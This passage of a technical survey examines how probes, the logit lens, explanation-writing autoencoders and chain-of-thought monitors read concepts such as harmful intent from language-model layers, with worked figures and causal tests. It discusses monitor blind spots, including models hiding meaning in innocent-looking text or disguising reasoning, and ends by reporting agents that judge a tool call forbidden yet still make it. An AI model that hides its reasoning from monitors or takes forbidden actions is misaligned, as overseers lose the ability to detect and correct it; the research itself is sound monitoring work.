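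The extra flexibility helped more on some other datasets. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the polynomial raised F1 from 46 to 58 and cut false alarms from 12.5% to 8.0% of harmless messages. These probes were trained on tens of thousands of examples. Oldfield and colleagues did not test small datasets, where they expect the polynomials and MLPs would need stronger regularisation.

Their layer sweeps compare the linear probe and the polynomial at the same layers. For Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the validation scores were:

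| Validation F1, % | Layer 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 94.99 | 95.21 | 95.52 | 95.08 | 94.53 | 94.23 |
| Polynomial, degree 5 | 97.00 | 97.12 | 97.25 | 97.18 | 96.90 | 96.63 |

At a threshold of 96%, the polynomial detects harmful requests at every layer in the table, while the linear probe detects them at none. But both peak at layer 12, as they do on the validation set for Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer of the smaller model, the polynomial closes between 39% and 43% of the gap between the linear probe's score and a perfect score, so it raises the scores without much changing how they vary across layers.

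For this concept and these two models, the best layer for a linear probe was also the best layer for the stronger polynomial probe. The sweeps began at layer 8 in the 3B model and layer 10 in the 8B model, where the linear probe was already close to its peak performance, so they cannot show whether the polynomial probe detects harmful requests earlier in the network, where the theory allows the largest difference between the two.

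### The model's own output layer as a reader

A researcher can also read a layer with the logit lens, as Dai and colleagues did for their second score. This method needs no training. It applies the model's own final normalisation and output layer to an activation from the middle of the network, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens to measure how readable an answer from a supplied document was at each layer. In one example, the document indicates "Google" but the model answers "Apple". The logit lens ranks "Google" first at layer 26, but not at the last layer. More generally, usable information in Llama models tended to be higher at intermediate layers than at the last one.

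The logit lens is one fixed function, not a predictive family, so its curve shows the log loss of a single reader. A linear classifier trained on the normalised activations could use the output layer's weights or better ones, so its best log loss is no higher than the logit lens's at any layer. A poor logit-lens score in an early layer may only mean that the layer stores the answer in a form the output layer can't decode.

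The decline near the end needs a different explanation, since the output layer is designed to read the last activation. These experiments use the document's answer as the label, and that answer may conflict with what the model learned in training. The late layers probably shift the output towards the learned answer, but a trained probe might still find the document's answer in those layers.

Reading the answer from the best earlier layer instead of the last raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 54% to 71%. All of the gain came from questions where the document did not match the model's own knowledge. When they matched, accuracy fell from 91% to 87%.

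### Readers that write explanations

A natural language autoencoder uses two fine-tuned copies of a model. The verbaliser writes a short English explanation of a single activation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Anthropic trained such a system for its Claude models and presents it as a way to turn a model's thoughts into text. A human or AI safety monitor can then read the explanation instead of the activation.

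Although the explanation cannot contain more Shannon information than the activation, it could still be more useful to a bounded reader, as the decrypted message was in the RSA example. Whether it is more useful depends on what the verbaliser writes, and we can't determine that from reconstruction scores. Denamganaï proves that if the verbaliser consistently swapped the meanings of words and the reconstructor reversed the swap, every reconstruction score would stay the same. A monitor that took the explanations at face value would then draw false conclusions.

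Denamganaï tested whether monitors could use explanations to tell when a hint had caused an answer. Like Hong and colleagues, Denamganaï labeled cases by comparing a model's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. In the positive cases, the model switched to the hinted option. In the control cases, the same kind of hint pointed to the answer the model had given without a hint.

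A linear probe on the activation just before the answer reached AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on two question sets for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. Monitors that read the explanations instead had to decide whether the hint drove the answer or the model reached it on its own. Denamganaï compared their scores with those of the same monitors reading an explanation of a different prompt. For every monitor, the matching explanation closed at most 8% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint.

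The probe's overall scores could come partly from a shortcut. The hinted option is always wrong in the positive cases and usually right in the controls, so a reader with access to the correct answers can reach an AUROC of 0.82 on one of the question sets without any information about the hint's effect. This shortcut fails on questions where both the model's own answer and the hinted one were wrong, yet the probe for Qwen still reached 0.84 on them. That result is better evidence that the activation contains information about the hint's influence, although the sample was small and the 95% interval runs from 0.67 to 0.96.

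The comparison also favours the probe. Denamganaï trained it on labelled examples of this task and chose the token position, out of nine, where it worked best. The verbaliser received no question and had to describe the activation in general. Its description left out a fact that the linear probe could find, but a verbaliser trained to report such influences might include it.

The linear probe had no clear advantage on a different concept. Denamganaï wrote short, true accounts of ordinary conversations and changed one or two facts in each to make false versions. A language model that read the conversation almost always picked the true account, closing 99.7% of the gap to a perfect score. When it read the explanation instead, it closed 12% of the gap for Qwen and 26% for Gemma. A linear probe trained to predict a summary vector of the conversation closed 17% for Qwen, but the probe's gain was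 no longer statistically significant after Denamganaï reworded the true accounts.

Monitors that read the explanations did much better at telling which conversation an activation came from. The explanations therefore convey the general topic but lose many of the details. Two other readers did not close this gap. The language model gained at most 7% when it read the 30 most likely tokens from the logit lens. It gained 19% for Gemma when it read text from an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The Activation Oracle result is not the best such a system can do, because Denamganaï gave it one generic request, "Describe this text.", instead of asking about the disputed facts.

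### Monitors of written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read this text without access to activations, but what it learns depends on its own abilities. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) distinguish what the reasoning contains from what a monitor can do with it.

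Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning, O the output and Y a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The best possible monitor that reads both the prompt and the reasoning is more accurate than the best one that reads only the prompt by an amount δ, where

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

If the reasoning adds 0.005 nats of information about cheating, for example, it can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The bound doesn't determine how much of that improvement a real monitor will achieve.

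Reasoning can also be closely tied to the output without helping the monitor. Anwar and colleagues split the information that the reasoning provides about the output into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

If the reasoning reveals only which variable names the program will use, the information about cheating, I(Y; Z | X), is zero, while the remaining part is positive. A monitor may therefore learn nothing about the property of interest even from written reasoning that the model needs to solve a task.

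They measure the average divergence between the ideal monitor's probabilities and a real monitor's, which plays the same role as the V-entropy gap for a probe. They show that this divergence is at most the sum of two errors. The information gap is the monitor's error in predicting the model's output from the model's reasoning, and the elicitation error is its error in judging the property once it knows the output.

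A larger or better-prompted monitor may reduce the elicitation error, which Anwar and colleagues expect to be the bigger problem for current models. But if a model hides its meaning in innocent-looking text, the information gap can be the bigger problem. In theory, using a model as its own monitor removes this gap, because its predictions of the output match its own behaviour. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to disguise its reasoning was best monitored by itself.

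An operator can estimate which error matters more by showing the monitor the finished program. If the monitor still misjudges the program, the problem is its judgement. If it now judges correctly, either the reasoning did not contain enough information to predict what the model was going to do, or the monitor failed to work it out.

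## Separating what a layer adds from what it carries forward

If a linear probe for harmful intent scores equally well at every layer from 12 to 25, the model may have detected the intent by layer 12 and only carried the result forward through the residual stream after that.

A probe's score can rise at a layer that did not compute the concept, so it can be a mistake to assign a concept to the layer where the curve rises most steeply, as one rule does. Attention may have copied the result from another token, which a researcher can check by probing the other positions at earlier layers. The activation vectors may also have become longer, which helps a probe trained with a penalty on large weights.

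A layer can also make a concept easier to read by reducing variation that interferes with it. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts lie 1 unit apart on average along the direction a probe reads. Differences in topic spread each class along the same direction with a standard deviation of 2 units, and the probe cannot subtract them. The AUROC is then 0.64. If the next layer cuts the standard deviation to 0.5 units, the AUROC rises to 0.92, even though the classes are still 1 unit apart on average.

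### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues proposed a way to measure what an activation adds to something the reader already has. Let B be a baseline, such as a word's embedding, and let A be the activation under study. The conditional usable information is

I_V(A → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | A, B)

To estimate it, a researcher trains two probes, one on B joined to A and the other on B joined to a vector of zeros. The estimate is the difference between their held-out losses. This procedure is called conditional probing.

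The more common method trains one probe on A alone and one on B alone, then subtracts their scores. This can mislead when A and B hold different parts of the label. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "love". Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this representation does worse than a probe on the embedding, and the subtraction gives a negative number. Conditional probing gives a positive number because the representation adds the part of speech of ambiguous words, which the embedding lacks.

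Like ordinary usable information, the measure cannot be negative as long as the reader can ignore any of its inputs. Linear probes can do this, but an MLP with a frozen random first layer cannot, because that layer has already mixed A and B.

Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo, using linear probes and taking the embedding layer as the baseline. By simple subtraction, the first layer above the embeddings held 0.20 bits more information about part of speech than the embeddings did, and the second held 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, halving the gap between the layers. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that the first layer's advantage came partly from probes recognising individual words more easily there.

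The effect is clearer in RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers above its embeddings. For each property, the table shows how much higher the loss of a single-layer probe was at layer 12 than at the layer where the loss was lowest.

| Property | Starting layer | Increase in loss by layer 12, bits | The same, with embeddings supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 4 | 0.044 | 0.007 |
| Grammatical relation | 4 | 0.119 | 0.089 |
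| Named entities | 4 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Sentiment | 7 | 0.121 | 0.112 |

About five-sixths of the apparent decline for part of speech disappears once the probe also has the embeddings. The late layers made the word's identity harder to read but kept nearly everything the model had worked out from context. For sentiment, the decline is almost as large with the embeddings as without them, so the late layers obscured information that the embeddings could not supply.

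Differences of a few thousandths of a bit in these results are probably noise. At layer 4, for example, the sentiment probe's loss was 0.545 bits without the embeddings and 0.549 with them, although an extra input cannot raise the lowest achievable loss.

For a safety monitor, the baseline could be the score of a text classifier the operator already runs. Conditional probing then measures whether adding the activations would improve on that baseline. When measuring headroom, by contrast, the probe never receives the simple features. Garg's Othello-GPT test was a conditional probe scored by accuracy, since it added activations to a summary of the moves.

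### What one layer adds to the one before

The baseline can also be the previous layer. Let A_ℓ be the activation after layer ℓ, and let the layer's update be

Δ_ℓ = A_ℓ − A_(ℓ−1)

which is the sum of its attention and MLP outputs. A linear reader that sees both layers computes a score of the form

u · A_(ℓ−1) + v · A_ℓ + b = (u + v) · A_(ℓ−1) + v · Δ_ℓ + b

The right-hand side is the score of a linear reader that sees the previous layer and the update, with weights u + v and v. The conversion also works in reverse: weights p and q on the right correspond to u = p − q and v = q on the left. If the weights have no limit, the two readers can compute exactly the same scores, so their lowest losses are equal:

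H_V(Y | A_(ℓ−1), A_ℓ) = H_V(Y | A_(ℓ−1), Δ_ℓ)

Subtracting each side from H_V(Y | A_(ℓ−1)) gives

I_V(A_ℓ → Y | A_(ℓ−1)) = I_V(Δ_ℓ → Y | A_(ℓ−1))

Someone who already has the previous layer therefore gains as much from the new layer as from its update. We call this amount the layer's gain.

The gain is at least as large as the rise in the layerwise curve. A reader of both layers can ignore the older one, so its lowest loss is no higher than that of a reader of the new layer alone:

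H_V(Y | A_(ℓ−1), A_ℓ) ≤ H_V(Y | A_ℓ)

Subtracting both sides from H_V(Y | A_(ℓ−1)) reverses the inequality:

gain ≥ I_V(A_ℓ → Y) − I_V(A_(ℓ−1) → Y)

The difference between the two sides is I_V(A_(ℓ−1) → Y | A_ℓ), which is what a reader of the new layer could still learn from the old one. This is the layer's loss of usable information, and it gives an exact equation:

change in the curve = gain − loss

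A layerwise curve shows only the net effect of each layer, so a layer can add usable information even where the curve is flat or falling.

Suppose a monitor has to sort instructions into four equally common types, based on whether they are harmful or harmless and whether they come from the user or a document. The label has 2 bits of entropy. After layer 11, one coordinate of the activation is +1 for harmful instructions and −1 for harmless ones, and nothing indicates the source. The table gives the usable information for a linear reader after each of four things layer 12 might do.

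| What layer 12 does | Layer 11 alone | Layer 12 alone | Both | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes the source | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Writes the source, erases harmfulness | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Writes the source with 11% errors, erases harmfulness | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A layer that does nothing and a layer that swaps one fact for the other both produce a flat curve. The curve can also fall by half a bit even though the layer has added half a bit, if it loses more than it adds.

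### Limits of the measure

A positive gain does not prove that the layer computed the concept. If the probe reads one token, the gain includes anything that attention brought in from other tokens. It also includes anything already present in nonlinear form that the layer made linear. A layer could also restore something that was linearly readable several layers earlier but not in the layer just before. Conditioning on more layers and positions would rule out some of these explanations, but would require a much larger probe.

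The equality between the new layer and its update also depends on unlimited weights. Suppose the best score uses only the update, with weights v. A probe trained on the two layers has to subtract the earlier layer from the new one, so it needs weights −v and v, which give a squared penalty of 2|v|². A probe trained on the update directly has a penalty of |v|². If the best score instead uses only the new layer, the penalties are reversed. Two penalised probes can therefore show different gains from the same information.

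When large weights are penalised, rescaling coordinates also changes how much penalty comes with using each input. Updates are often small compared with the stream, so standardising them allows smaller weights and reduces the penalty for using them. Dividing each activation by its own length is a bigger problem because the divisor varies from prompt to prompt. The difference between two activations rescaled this way is not a rescaled update, so the equality no longer holds, even with no limit on the weights.

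A probe on two layers also has twice as many weights to fit (8,192 in Llama-3.1-8B), and with a few hundred prompts it may overfit enough to make the estimated gain negative. The zeros in the comparison probe do not correct for this, because weights on zeros cannot overfit. Replacing the zeros with activations from randomly chosen other prompts could correct for it, because both probes could then overfit equally.

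### Probing the update directly

A simpler approach is to train a probe on the update alone. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to find where models represent abstract patterns. The sequences follow rules such as ABBA, which can appear as "cat dog dog cat" or, in a second vocabulary with no words in common, as "oil pig pig oil". Each prompt contains two complete examples of a rule and the first three words of a third example. The probe is trained to classify which of six rules the prompt follows.

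Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on one vocabulary and tested it on the other, so it could not succeed by memorising words. As a control, they trained a similar probe to name the last visible word. In Qwen3-8B, the rule was easiest to read from the middle layers' updates, where the word was harder to read. They saw the same overall pattern in four other models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

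The test on new words is a strength of the design, but each probe had only 120 training examples, with 20 sequences per rule in each vocabulary. The probes also used the same penalty at every layer, which puts layers with small updates at a disadvantage unless the updates are first put on a common scale.

A more basic problem is that the probe measures I_V(Δ_ℓ → Y) rather than the layer's gain. A layer that repeats what the stream already contains can score well while adding nothing. A layer that erases a concept can also score well, because erasing a concept means writing its negative, which a linear probe can read just as easily. In the example where layer 12 writes the source and erases harmfulness, a probe on the update would extract 2 bits, although the gain is 1 bit.

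Zhang and colleagues found that updates in the outer layers tend to reinforce directions already in the residual stream, while updates in the middle layers are more often unrelated or opposed to them. Some of the high scores for rules in the middle layers could therefore come from updates that remove existing directions rather than add new ones.

A probe that reads only the update can also miss what a layer contributes. Suppose the stream contains the concept plus some interference, y + n, and the layer's update is −n. If y and n are independent, the update alone carries no information about y, but adding it to the stream leaves exactly y. A conditional probe that sees both the previous layer and the update would detect this gain, without counting repetition or erasure as one.

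### Following a concept's direction through the layers

Two proposals from 2026 look at how a concept's direction changes with depth. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, argues that a concept forms over a range of layers, so picking the single best layer hides the process. The method uses pairs of sentences that do and do not express a concept, and calculates their separation at each layer:

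S(ℓ) = (distance between the two class means) / √(average within-class variance, summed over coordinates)

Dividing by the spread removes the effect of a uniform change of scale. Henry then splits the curve at the valleys between its peaks and calls each segment a concept allocation zone. Every layer belongs to a zone, and a concept has 2.2 zones per model on average. Henry also measures velocity, which is the smoothed change in separation from layer to layer, and coherence, which is the share of all variation that lies along a single direction.

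Henry acknowledges that separation does not reliably track what a linear probe can read. Suppose the class means lie 2 units apart along one axis, where each class has a standard deviation of 0.1. A linear probe separates the classes almost perfectly, but if an unrelated axis has a standard deviation of 10, S is only 0.2. A layer that shrinks the unrelated spread to 1 raises S to 2 without improving the probe's performance.

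Henry published seven predictions before running the full analysis. Three failed, and the study could not settle the other four. One of the failed predictions was that concepts form in a similar order in different models. The evidence for a shared order depends heavily on how one defines a concept's main zone. The median rank correlation with the average order was 0.05 when Henry defined the main zone by a combined score, and 0.43 when it was the zone with the tallest peak. A companion study of 17 concepts, which also used the tallest peak, found a moderate correlation of 0.40.

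In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tracks a concept's direction across layers, defining it at each layer as the difference between the two class means. Across 29 models and 17 concepts, the directions at the start and end of a zone had an average cosine similarity of 0.285. In seven models, estimates from separate halves of the data at the same layer agreed at about 0.97, so noise is unlikely to explain such a large change. But Henry made the split-half comparison at the peak of the curve, and estimates at the start of a zone are probably noisier.

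A concept's direction at a later layer can have a low cosine with its earlier direction even if the network still carries the concept in the earlier direction. Suppose an early layer contributes (1, 0) to the difference between the means, and a later layer adds (0, 3). The total is (1, 3), and its cosine with the original direction is 0.32. The early contribution is unchanged, and a probe that reads only the first coordinate would work as before. In a network that keeps adding to its residual stream, a change in the concept's direction may largely reflect what later layers have added.

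Henry recommends reading a concept at the "handoff layer", just after a zone ends, arguing that the direction has stopped rotating by then. But Henry locates this layer from the valleys in the separation curve, without measuring rotation. For 45% of zones, it is the last layer of the network, where no further rotation is possible. Among the others, the direction's average cosine with the direction one layer earlier was 0.83, so in many cases it was still rotating.

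To compare layers, Henry removed the concept's direction from the activations and measured how much separation remained at the end of the network. Removal at the handoff layers worked better than removal at the peaks in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept. But handoff layers are never earlier than the peaks, and later removal leaves the network fewer layers to rebuild the concept. Compared with removal at other layers of similar depth, removal at the handoff layers worked better in only 263 of 493 cases, which is indistinguishable from chance, so Henry concludes that the advantage over the peaks comes from depth.

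Reading a concept matters more to a monitor than removing it, and the handoff layer had no clear advantage for reading either. In six of the models, the held-out AUROC of the difference-of-means probe differed by less than 0.006 on average between the handoff and peak layers, and the confidence interval included zero. The type of probe mattered more. At a fixed layer, logistic regression averaged 0.998 and the difference-of-means probe averaged 0.965. Most of that gap came from a minority of cases, concentrated in four concepts: deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation. Tracking the direction is useful for deciding whether a probe trained at one layer can be reused at another, but the evidence does not support choosing a layer by where the rotation stops.

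### Why middle layers can beat the last one

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the layers of several language models on 32 tasks that use activations to classify, group or rank texts. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

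One explanation they offer is that the last layer becomes too specialised for the training objective, which could also explain why many safety probes do worse in the late layers. If so, the late layers add information about the next token while making other properties harder to read. The sentiment results for RoBERTa, where the late decline remained after conditioning on the embeddings, fit this explanation.

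The other explanation is that middle layers compress the text, discarding noise but keeping what matters. Skean and colleagues measure compression with an entropy calculated from the token vectors of a prompt. If λ_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between those vectors, and p_i is each eigenvalue's share of their sum, the entropy is

S = −Σ p_i log p_i

One measure of a layer's vectors is high when they spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. In Pythia, a family of models that generate text from left to right, this measure dips in the middle layers, and the dip is deeper in larger models. It stays fairly high throughout BERT.

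This entropy does not measure information about a label. Multiplying one coordinate of every activation by 1,000 would make a single direction dominate and bring the entropy close to zero, but an unrestricted linear reader could still read the label equally well. Skean and colleagues also found that the entropy and several related measures correlate with task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M. This is fairly weak evidence, because any two quantities that change smoothly with depth are likely to be correlated. BERT's intermediate layers also outperform its last one, but without a pronounced dip in entropy, which is a further difficulty for the compression account.

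Image models partially test what causes the pattern. In four of the five that Skean and colleagues examined, accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. The exception was AIM, which learns by predicting the next patch of an image and performs best at intermediate layers. They conclude that next-item prediction is the main cause, but this is tentative because only one of the image models was trained that way. The rise in ViT, one of the other four, also has a simpler explanation. ViT was trained on labelled images, so its last layer had to make categories easy to read, as in the ResNet-50 that Alain and Bengio probed.

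## Causal tests of the claim that a concept was computed at a layer

A probe's score can rise at a layer that did not compute the concept, so a layerwise curve of probe scores is not enough to support a claim that layer 12 "computes" harmful intent. That claim could mean any of four things.

| Claim about layer 12 | What a layerwise curve supports | What would test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is readable there | The claim itself, for that kind of probe and data | New examples in which only the concept changes |
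| It first becomes readable there | The claim for the token positions probed, but not for others | Probing all positions at earlier layers, or blocking attention from other tokens |
| The layer's own operations produce it | Little, since copying or rescaling can also cause a rise | Removing the layer's outputs and checking whether the probe's score falls |
| The model uses it afterwards | Nothing | Changing the concept in the activation and checking whether the output changes |

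None of the last three claims implies another. A layer can write a second copy of a concept that was already readable, so it can produce the concept without being the first layer where it is readable. A model can also use a concept in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

### Patching, ablation and concept removal

Activation patching tests whether later layers use something in an activation. The researcher takes two prompts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible, runs the model on the harmful one, and saves its activation at layer 12 and the last token. The researcher then runs the harmless prompt, replaces the activation at the same layer and token with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish. Suppose the log-odds of a refusal are 3 for the harmful prompt, −2 for the harmless one and 2 for the patched run. The patch has closed

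(2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 80%

of the gap. The swapped activation carries everything that differs between the prompts, including whatever the first eleven layers wrote, so this result doesn't show that layer 12 produced anything. Swapping only layer 12's attention or MLP output is a narrower test.

Ablation removes a component's output, usually by replacing it with zeros or with its average over many prompts. The researcher then lets the rest of the model run. If the outcome is the probe's score, the ablation tests whether the component produces the concept, and if the outcome is the model's answer, it tests whether the model uses the component. For a linear probe at layer 12, the score splits exactly into what each layer wrote:

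s = b + w · h(0, t) + Σ w · [a(k, t) + m(k, t)]

where k runs from 1 to 12. If s is 4.0 and layer 12's two outputs contribute 2.5, deleting them leaves 1.5. The contribution may still be a copy. If it comes from attention, the information was probably present at another token, and the next step is to ablate the layers that wrote it there. Ablating an earlier layer also changes what later layers compute, so its total effect can differ from its own term in the sum. Any large ablation can damage the output too, so the researcher should compare it with an irrelevant ablation of the same size.

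Concept removal deletes one property and leaves the rest of the activation in place. The researcher trains a linear classifier for the property, takes its weight vector w, scaled to length 1, and subtracts the activation's component along it:

h′ = h − (w · h) w

After removing one direction, the researcher usually finds that others still predict the property. The researcher therefore trains a new classifier on the modified activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label. The rest of the network then runs on the resulting activations. This procedure, called iterative nullspace projection, removes only what linear classifiers can find, so a later nonlinear layer may still recover the property.

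### Inferring an order of processing from probes

Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount, produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, went further and inferred an order of processing. They trained a series of classifiers on the 24-layer version of BERT. Each classifier read a learned weighted average of all layers up to layer ℓ, and the gain from adding one more layer was

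Δ(ℓ) = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ − 1

The expected layer, Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summarises each task. Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran these steps in roughly the same order.

Because the expected layer is an average, it can hide late gains. If a task gains 6 points at layer 1, 3 at layer 2 and 1 at layer 10, its expected layer is 2.2, although some examples need layer 10. The order in which the probes settled on labels also varied between sentences. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, and relabelled it as an organisation (the team) only after labelling it as the thing being smoked.

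Tenney and colleagues also looked at which layers the classifier weighted most when it could read all of them. For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The gains show where easy examples become readable, and the weights show where the concept is most useful to the classifier, so neither identifies the layer that computed it. The researchers warned that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used".

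In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Most of the accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63% under both kinds of training.

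In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two strings start with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller activations retained less of this irrelevant information. They did not test transformers, but the residual stream of a large language model has thousands of coordinates, so irrelevant information seems at least as likely to survive there.

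Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested directly whether BERT uses grammatical properties to predict words. They removed these properties from the last layer of the smaller BERT model and measured how well it could still predict words. Before the removal, it predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy, % | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal, % | After removing as many random directions, % |
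|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can identify phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% achieved by guessing the most common label, yet removing the boundary information does not hurt BERT's word prediction. Removing coarse part of speech lowers word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 points for removing the same number of random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it involves removing 738 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions. That leaves almost nothing, and removing 738 random directions does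 nearly as much damage.

Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. This restored word accuracy to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%, so removing grammatical relations had also deleted other information. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

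The results cover only how information is used after the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries only in earlier layers. A concept that stays readable to the end of a language model could likewise be left over from a computation that finished earlier.

### The belief point

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, ask which parts of a model produce a probe's score. They replace the model's MLPs with an approximation in which each MLP's output is a sum of a few active features from a large set. Many features respond to a recognisable pattern, such as slurs or city names. They then use an attribution graph to trace how much each feature contributes to one chosen number. This is usually the score of the model's next token, but in Concept-Targeted Attribution it is the score of a linear probe.

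They build each graph at the concept's "belief point", the layer where the average probe score of positive examples rises most from the previous layer. Accuracy at that layer must also be close to the best. They argue that the steepest rise marks the layer where the model is building the concept, whereas high accuracy alone may only mean that the residual stream has retained the concept from a much earlier layer.

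For each prompt, one graph was made for the probe and one for the next token. The features that appeared in only one of the two graphs were then ablated. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

| Concept and belief point | Probe score before | Change without probe-only features | Next token changed | Change without token-only features | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
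| Toxicity, layer 22 | 102.5 | −61.2 | 0% | −0.7 | 100% |
| Sentiment, layer 21 | 28.3 | −40.4 | 0% | +0.4 | 100% |
| Reasoning, layer 15 | −21.4 | +5.1 | 0% | +0.5 | 92% |
| Truthfulness, layer 14 | 41.9 | −12.0 | 25% | 0.0 | 100% |

The fall in the toxicity score was expected, because the graph had identified the ablated features as contributing to it. The next token never changed, which shows that the model does not need these features to choose that token, even though they make toxicity readable. It might still use them for later tokens, or to adjust probabilities without changing which token ranks first. Ablating the features that appeared in both graphs lowered the toxicity score by 66.0 and changed the next token in 38% of cases, so the computations behind the score and the next token overlap.

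The separation is less clear for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by 29% and changed a quarter of the tokens, while removing the shared features lowered it by 93% and changed two thirds of them.

In Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, the pattern for toxicity held, and the score fell from 0.43 to −0.10 with no change in tokens. The truthfulness probe was barely better than guessing at its belief point, layer 1, where its accuracy was 55.2%. Only about 11 features were unique to the probe's graph, and removing them had almost no effect. For sentiment, ablation moved the score from −0.47 to +2.40, which is further from zero, although Palit and colleagues report that it correctly reduced the size of a negative score.

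These ablations cover features from all layers up to the belief point, so they don't show that the belief-point layer itself produced the concept. For toxicity in Gemma, other results in the paper suggest that this layer, layer 22, is more likely to amplify a signal than to create one. A probe can read toxicity from the early layers onwards, and two features in the very first layer, which respond to slurs and other derogatory words, explain much of the score. The graphs also change little after the early middle layers, with neighbouring layers sharing about 90% of their features.

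### Could longer activations cause the steepest rise?

The belief point depends on the raw score, w · h, where w has length 1 and h is the activation. This score equals the activation's length times the cosine of its angle to w. If a layer doubles every activation, every score doubles, but the two classes remain exactly as easy to separate.

Activations tend to get longer with depth, and steady percentage growth alone would make a score rise most steeply at the end of the network. If each layer lengthens the activations by 10% and changes nothing else, a score of 10 at layer 1 becomes 24 at layer 10 and 98 at layer 25. The increase per layer grows from 1.0 at layer 2 to 9.0 at layer 25, while AUROC is the same at every layer.

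The raw score depends strongly on scale. At the belief points for toxicity, it averaged 102.5 in Gemma and 0.43 in Llama, although the probes were about equally accurate, at 90.0% and 90.9%.

The score of the positive examples can also rise because both classes move in the same direction. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean activations of the two classes and D the distance between them. If w points from μ₋ to μ₊, as in a difference-of-means probe, then

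w · μ₊ = w · (μ₊ + μ₋)/2 + D/2

The first term is an offset that the classes share, so it can grow from layer to layer without helping the probe separate them. Such an offset could explain why all the prompts in Gemma's reasoning ablations scored below zero, even though the probe used there classified 87.6% of validation examples correctly.

Longer activations can't fully explain the Gemma results, because they would affect all four concepts at similar layers, and the belief points range from layer 14 to layer 22. But they could well have pushed the points for toxicity and sentiment towards the end of the 26-layer network. Palit and colleagues don't report the length of the activations at each layer, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened. Dividing D by the standard deviation of the scores within each class would give a better curve, because it removes both the scale and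 the shared offset. Even then, the steepest rise would only suggest a layer to ablate.

### Readable but not acted on

Agents sometimes choose an action that they judge to be forbidden. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated workspace where a policy forbids a tool call that would otherwise work. In one version of each scenario, the model judges the call by answering ALLOW or BLOCK, and in the other it chooses its next action. The model correctly answered BLOCK but preferred the forbidden call in 16 of 60 held-out scenarios for Qwen3-32B, 35 for Mistral-Small-3.2 and all 60 for Gemma3-27B.

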